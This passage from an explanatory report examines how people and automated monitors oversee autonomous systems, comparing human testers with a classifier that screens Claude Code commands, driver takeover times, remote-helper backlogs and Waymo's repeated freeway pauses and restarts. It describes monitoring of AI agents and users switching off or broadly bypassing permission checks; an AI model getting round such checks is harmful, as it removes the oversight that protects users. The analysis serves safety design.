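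Another safeguard, already part of the invented firm's freeze, is never to block an action that lowers risk. The argument for it rests mainly on logic and on cases like Knight's. But it can be hard to know which actions lower risk. Selling the coin would have reduced the hedged trader's risk only if the trader had also closed the futures position. Moving out of traffic usually makes a car safer, but it was the most dangerous thing the car could do with someone underneath.

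Having different fallbacks for different situations raises the same problem. Cruise's repair shows that a better choice of response would have helped in one known collision. But choosing among more responses requires a more accurate diagnosis, which is hard to rely on just after a crash. In one set of tests, Jäger and colleagues' robot did worse with two fallbacks than with either alone. A sensible compromise is a default that does little harm if the diagnosis is wrong, with other responses available only when there is good evidence for them. After a collision with an unidentified object on a city street, the default would be to stay still and call a person. It might have to be different on a motorway, where standing in a lane risks another crash.

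The remaining proposal is to reduce risk early, before a lender or a storm forces the reduction. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money, borrows $300 million and holds $400 million of shares. Its lender allows holdings of up to five times the fund's own money. Shares then fall 10 per cent, which leaves $360 million of shares and $60 million of the fund's own money, a ratio of six. If selling cost nothing, the fund could get back to five by selling $60 million. But if it loses 5 per cent of whatever it sells in the falling market, it has to sell $80 million, because the $4 million loss reduces its own money to $56 million and lowers the amount it may hold.

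If the fund had sold $100 million of shares a month earlier, at a cost of 0.5 per cent, it would have held $300 million of shares when prices fell. It would have lost $30.5 million in total instead of $44 million, and its ratio would have been below four, so the lender could not have forced it to sell anything. It would also have sold when there were buyers, without pushing other funds past their limits. If prices had not fallen, the fund would have paid $500,000 and given up the return on $100 million of shares.

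The damage from forced selling is well documented. August 2007 is one case, and Aldridge and Krawciw's recent examples include the forced deleveraging of a $45 billion fund run by human judgement. Direct evidence that reducing positions early works better is harder to find, because there is little to study when a firm avoids a crisis.

Waymo has tried both. It paused its San Francisco service on 25 December 2025 because of a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. On 18 November 2026 it reduced the fleet but kept some cars running until they got stuck. Four days later, it announced that it would pause the service from four o'clock the next morning because another storm and unusually high tides were forecast, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). People lost their rides in a holiday week,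 but they had notice, and a car parked before the rain starts cannot block a flooded street. Forced selling is seldom forecast, so the trading firm could get the same benefit only by always keeping its positions smaller and accepting a lower profit on ordinary days.

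## How well do people intervene and restart?

Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the collision, but the car had already started to drag the pedestrian. A developer who relies on people to contain failures needs to know how often those people notice a failure and how long they take to act. Researchers have measured this for people who approve a machine's actions and people who take over from it. The evidence on responding to many machines at once, and on restarting them, is mostly case histories.

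### Approving one command after another

Claude Code users can review each command that might do harm themselves, or use auto mode, in which a second model does the checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment comparing the two.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run, whatever the tester answered.

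The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. The automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers rejected 6 that the classifier allowed. The other two numbers in this table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
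|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If either the tester or the classifier could block commands, together they would have stopped 943 of them, or 89.6 per cent. Adding a person to the classifier would therefore have stopped almost no additional commands. The testers caught about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5 per cent of the 116 it missed, where a second check would have been useful.

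The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue or habit could explain this. Alternatively, people who approve everything quickly may get through more requests and so make up more of the testers late in a session.

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task somewhat like looking for weapons in X-rayed bags at an airport. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. A person approving a trading policy's orders would be looking for failures far rarer than one in a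 hundred.

Anthropic's experiment has some weaknesses as a guide to other work. The testers used an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose and less idea of which commands were normal for the project, though people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. The published comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100 per cent. In Anthropic's test on its own staff's actions, however, the classifier seldom blocked harmless ones. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. The gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is still so wide that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of it.

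Records of real use show the same pattern as the experiment, though they are weaker evidence. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

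### What people are asked to approve

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, but they reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. The high approval rate alone does not show carelessness, since most of the requests are probably harmless.

Part of the difference must come from the plans themselves. Users may reject a safe plan because it is not what they wanted, so the 39 per cent rejection rate does not measure how often they detect unsafe plans. But users see a plan before the work starts, it covers a decision they care about, and they can judge it against what they asked for. A single command reaches them in the middle of something else and may make sense only if they have followed the previous forty. Zhang's reviews of AllPath's proposals were more like reviews of plans, and he vetoed two of the six.

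Many users also stop approving commands altogether. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Nearly all of these rules were so broad that in practice they allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. If a company requires approval for every command, its staff may therefore end up reviewing few of them.

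Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems (those that customers depend on) themselves. This is consistent with the experiment if such changes are few and the reviewer knows the system well. Similarly, the trading firm could have its risk officer approve each week's position limits and leave individual orders to a program.

The firm could also test its approvers as Anthropic did, by occasionally planting a harmful request in the queue, set up so that approving it would do no damage. If an officer caught only 3 of 20 planted requests, the firm would learn before a crash that approval was giving it little protection.

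### Taking over from a machine

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument about supervision in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with process plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts they could not automate, which are usually the hardest. They also install a machine because it does the job better than a person, then ask that person to check it.

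Bainbridge gave several reasons to expect people to intervene poorly. Even a motivated person cannot stay alert for more than about half an hour while watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years supervising may be a beginner again in an emergency. Taking control also requires knowing what the process has been doing. Plant operators used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but they have no such time when an alarm sounds. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, may need the largest investment in training. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues include preserving people's competence among the six capabilities in their design for supervising AI agents at banks.

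Automated driving has produced the most measurements of how fast people take over. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019). In a typical study, a car drives itself while the person in the driver's seat reads or plays a game. The car then sounds an alarm, and the researchers time how long the person takes to brake or steer. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they had a device in their hands or were looking away from the road. They were quicker in urgent situations and when they had already taken over once in the same experiment.

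The effect of earlier practice suggests that takeovers will be slower in real rare conditions than in simulators. A volunteer in a simulator expects something to happen within the hour, but the owner of a reliable car might drive for two years before the first alarm.

Designers also need to allow for slow drivers, not just the average one. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that 26 drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take over when there was no emergency. At 108 km/h, a car travels 81 metres in 2.7 seconds and 780 metres in 26. Suppose a manufacturer allows ten seconds, and one driver in 50 needs longer. With 10,000 takeover requests a day across all its cars, 200 drivers a day would be late, so the car needs to be able to stop safely by itself when the driver doesn't respond in time.

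People may need time to regain steady control after they take over. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the car handed back control. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (2022), by Bradley Weaver and Patricia DeLucia, covered 48 articles and examined both the timing of takeovers and the quality of the driving. Drivers took over less well when they had been doing other tasks, especially tasks that used their eyes or hands. There was weak evidence that they also did worse with less time. Giving them extra information during the takeover made no measurable difference, so a better display may not solve the problem.

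Keeping people attentive may not be enough either. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable car on a test track for about half an hour. The researchers had told them that the car had limits and that they were responsible for it, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Then the vehicle in front moved aside and revealed a stationary car or a large bag, which the automation did not avoid. Twenty-one people hit the object while looking at it, apparently because they had come to expect the car to avoid it.

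The risk officer at 10:30 was in a similar position, having seen the policy recover from most earlier losses. The officer's task was also harder than a driver's, because drivers can see an obstacle and know that braking will help, while the officer had to work out what a loss of $3 million meant. Drivers' takeover times of a few seconds therefore don't apply to trading. Knight's staff, who had to diagnose the problem, took 45 minutes.

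### Answering many calls at once

A fleet can also have too few people to help when many of its machines need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote helper to confirm that it is safe to go, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A burst of requests created a backlog, so some cars waited for an answer in streets that were already jammed.

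A queue of this kind can grow very fast. Suppose a company has 50 helpers who take 30 seconds over each request, so together they can clear 100 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, its cars send an average of 50 a minute. If the cars send requests independently, they will send between 36 and 64 in about 95% of minutes, and the company will seem to have far more helpers than it needs. But a blackout affects all the cars at once, so their requests are no longer independent.

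| Requests per minute | Requests waiting after ten minutes | Wait for a request sent then |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 120 | 200 | 2 minutes |
| 150 | 500 | 5 minutes |
| 200 | 1,000 | 10 minutes |

If the rate then drops from 200 back to 50, the helpers need another 20 minutes to clear the backlog, so ten bad minutes cause half an hour of delays. The real effect could be worse, because a car that waits at a junction holds up others, which may then need help too. Waymo's numbers must have been smaller than these. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed confirmation, they would have averaged about 15 a minute over eight hours. The delays came from how the requests bunched together and how many people were available to answer them.

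The company could employ 100 helpers, at least half of whom would have nothing to do on most days. It could decide beforehand what a car does when nobody answers within, for example, a minute. Waymo chose a third option, which was to have its cars request confirmation less often. It had introduced the confirmations out of caution during its early deployment, when they were adequate for smaller outages. After the blackout, it began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The change is worthwhile if the helpers nearly always confirmed what the car proposed, because the checks then mostly added delay. If the helpers sometimes prevented a mistake, the change also removes some protection.

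As the blackout continued, Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Returning them in waves was also a way to limit demand, since the cars did not all have to move through the dark city at once.

Trading desks can face the same problem. Suppose one risk officer covers 20 policies, and a sharp fall in the index sets off a warning for all of them at 10:30. If each one takes five minutes to judge, the officer will have decided on seven by 11:05, when the loss in the invented incident reached $10 million. The other 13 policies would reach their close-out limits before anyone looked at them.

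### Waymo's return to the freeways

People have more time to decide on a restart than to approve an action or take over, so their restart decisions should be better. Waymo's freeway service is a test of this. The company began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them twice in 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

The events up to June in the table below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* covers the return of public rides. Rivers and Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) covers the autumn, drawing on a later recall filing.

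| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has put new measures in place. |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction. The next day, Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has found and addressed the root causes. |
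| 16 June | Waymo starts to install new software. |
| 25 June | Cars begin to return to freeways. |
| 29 July | Public freeway rides resume, first in Phoenix. |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents occur in closed freeway lanes. |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed. |
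| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. |

Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets. It filed a new recall on 19 November and was still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes.

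Waymo made changes three times, and each time its cars later entered closed lanes again. The April measures may still have worked on the problem they were meant for, since the cars missed signs at closed ramps in April but drove between cones from the next lane in May. KataGo had a similar difficulty with altered rings, where each repair left a variation uncovered.

Something similar may have happened with school buses. In November, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether a late-2025 software update had failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

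These cases do not show how often restarts fail in general. A restart that goes well makes no news, and nobody has counted those.

### What would have justified the summer restart?

In May Waymo set itself the sensible condition of finding and addressing the root causes. The recall report gives the cause as putting too much priority on avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone." These faults need different repairs, and the report doesn't specify which fault or faults affected each car.

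NHTSA's copy of the first version of the report, which Waymo submitted on 17 June, describes the remedy only in general terms. Eight days later, cars began to return to the freeways. According to the more specific version of 2 July, the new software recognises construction zones better, ranks them above other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and enabled remote staff to help more if a car got into one. Neither version includes test results. When public rides resumed, according to Gizmodo, Waymo said it was returning to areas with construction after updates "designed to improve performance" there. The case for a restart depends on what the updates achieved, which this statement doesn't describe.

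At a minimum, Waymo could have shown that the new software correctly handles recordings of the 13 incidents in April and May. Cruise made a similar claim about its own fix. But a developer would almost certainly pass such a test, because it wrote the software with those incidents in mind.

Closures that the developers had not used would have given better evidence. Suppose the fleet passes 50 separate freeway closures a night. By the rule for clean tests, 300 closures without an entry, or six nights, would show with 95 per cent confidence that the cars enter fewer than one in 100. That could still mean an entry about every two nights. To show a rate below one in 1,000, or one entry every 20 nights, Waymo would need 3,000 closures without an entry, which would take 60 nights.

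Waymo had 34 days between the cars' return and the first public rides. At the hypothetical rate of 50 closures a day, the cars would have encountered 1,700 closures in that time. Even if they had entered none of them, the underlying rate could still have been about one entry every 11 nights. The eight autumn incidents averaged one every five days, though the fleet may have been driving more by then.

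Results have to be counted per closure rather than per car, because copies of the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place. Seven cars entered closed lanes on one night in May. If they all met the same line of cones, the software failed once. Likewise, seven cars passing one closure correctly is closer to one success than to seven.

The incident rate also depends on which closures are counted. In May, Waymo said that its cars passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. At that pace, eight incidents in 37 days would be about one in 46,000 passages. But most of those passages were probably on ordinary streets, where a closed lane looks different and traffic is slower, so this is a poor estimate of the rate on freeways.

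Waymo could have collected the evidence faster by sending cars with specialists behind the wheel to closures that road agencies had announced. If a car enters a closure, the specialist can brake before it reaches the workers, and Waymo can record the entry as a test result. Waymo was testing on freeways this way again in November.

### A good average and a bad condition

Waymo's general safety record is strong. Sataua reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers in similar conditions, and 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. Waymo estimates that it prevented 841 injury-causing crashes. Combined with the 82 per cent reduction, this implies that its cars had about 185 such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,026.

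Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the miles. A more direct problem for the freeway decision is that the record covers only crashes, and none of the closed-lane incidents led to one. A car could drive through construction sites every week without changing either percentage, as long as it didn't crash.

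Some people who cannot take a Waymo on the freeway will ride with a human driver instead. If Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers also holds on freeways, a long pause causes some crashes. In the restart model, this adds to the harm of inspecting before restarting. But Waymo could keep running on ordinary streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week, so it kept most of the benefit while suspending the driving it could not yet do safely.

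### Who decides the next restart?

In the summer, Waymo's own committees decided when to stop and resume, but in California the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) now has to agree. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson says the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the May incidents. The restriction stays until Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. It has given no timeline.

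The DMV's condition covers emergency vehicles because of an incident on 6 November. Highway patrol cars were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and a Waymo tried to pass them, going briefly onto the shoulder. The condition is therefore wider than the fault behind the May pause, as it should be if each repair so far has left a related fault in place.

The DMV's order covers only California. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that Waymo restricted its freeway driving elsewhere to "evaluate our performance." Waymo, which loses revenue during the pause, will therefore decide for itself when to end it in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

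"Reliably" doesn't specify a number, so the DMV and Waymo could disagree about whether 300 or 3,000 clean closures are enough. Before the tests begin, they could agree on that number and on what would close the freeways to Waymo again. Eleven incidents took place between 1 October and 9 November before California acted. If Waymo had resumed in July under a rule that freeway driving stops after one entry into an active construction zone until an outside reviewer agrees to a restart, the first of those incidents would have ended freeway driving.
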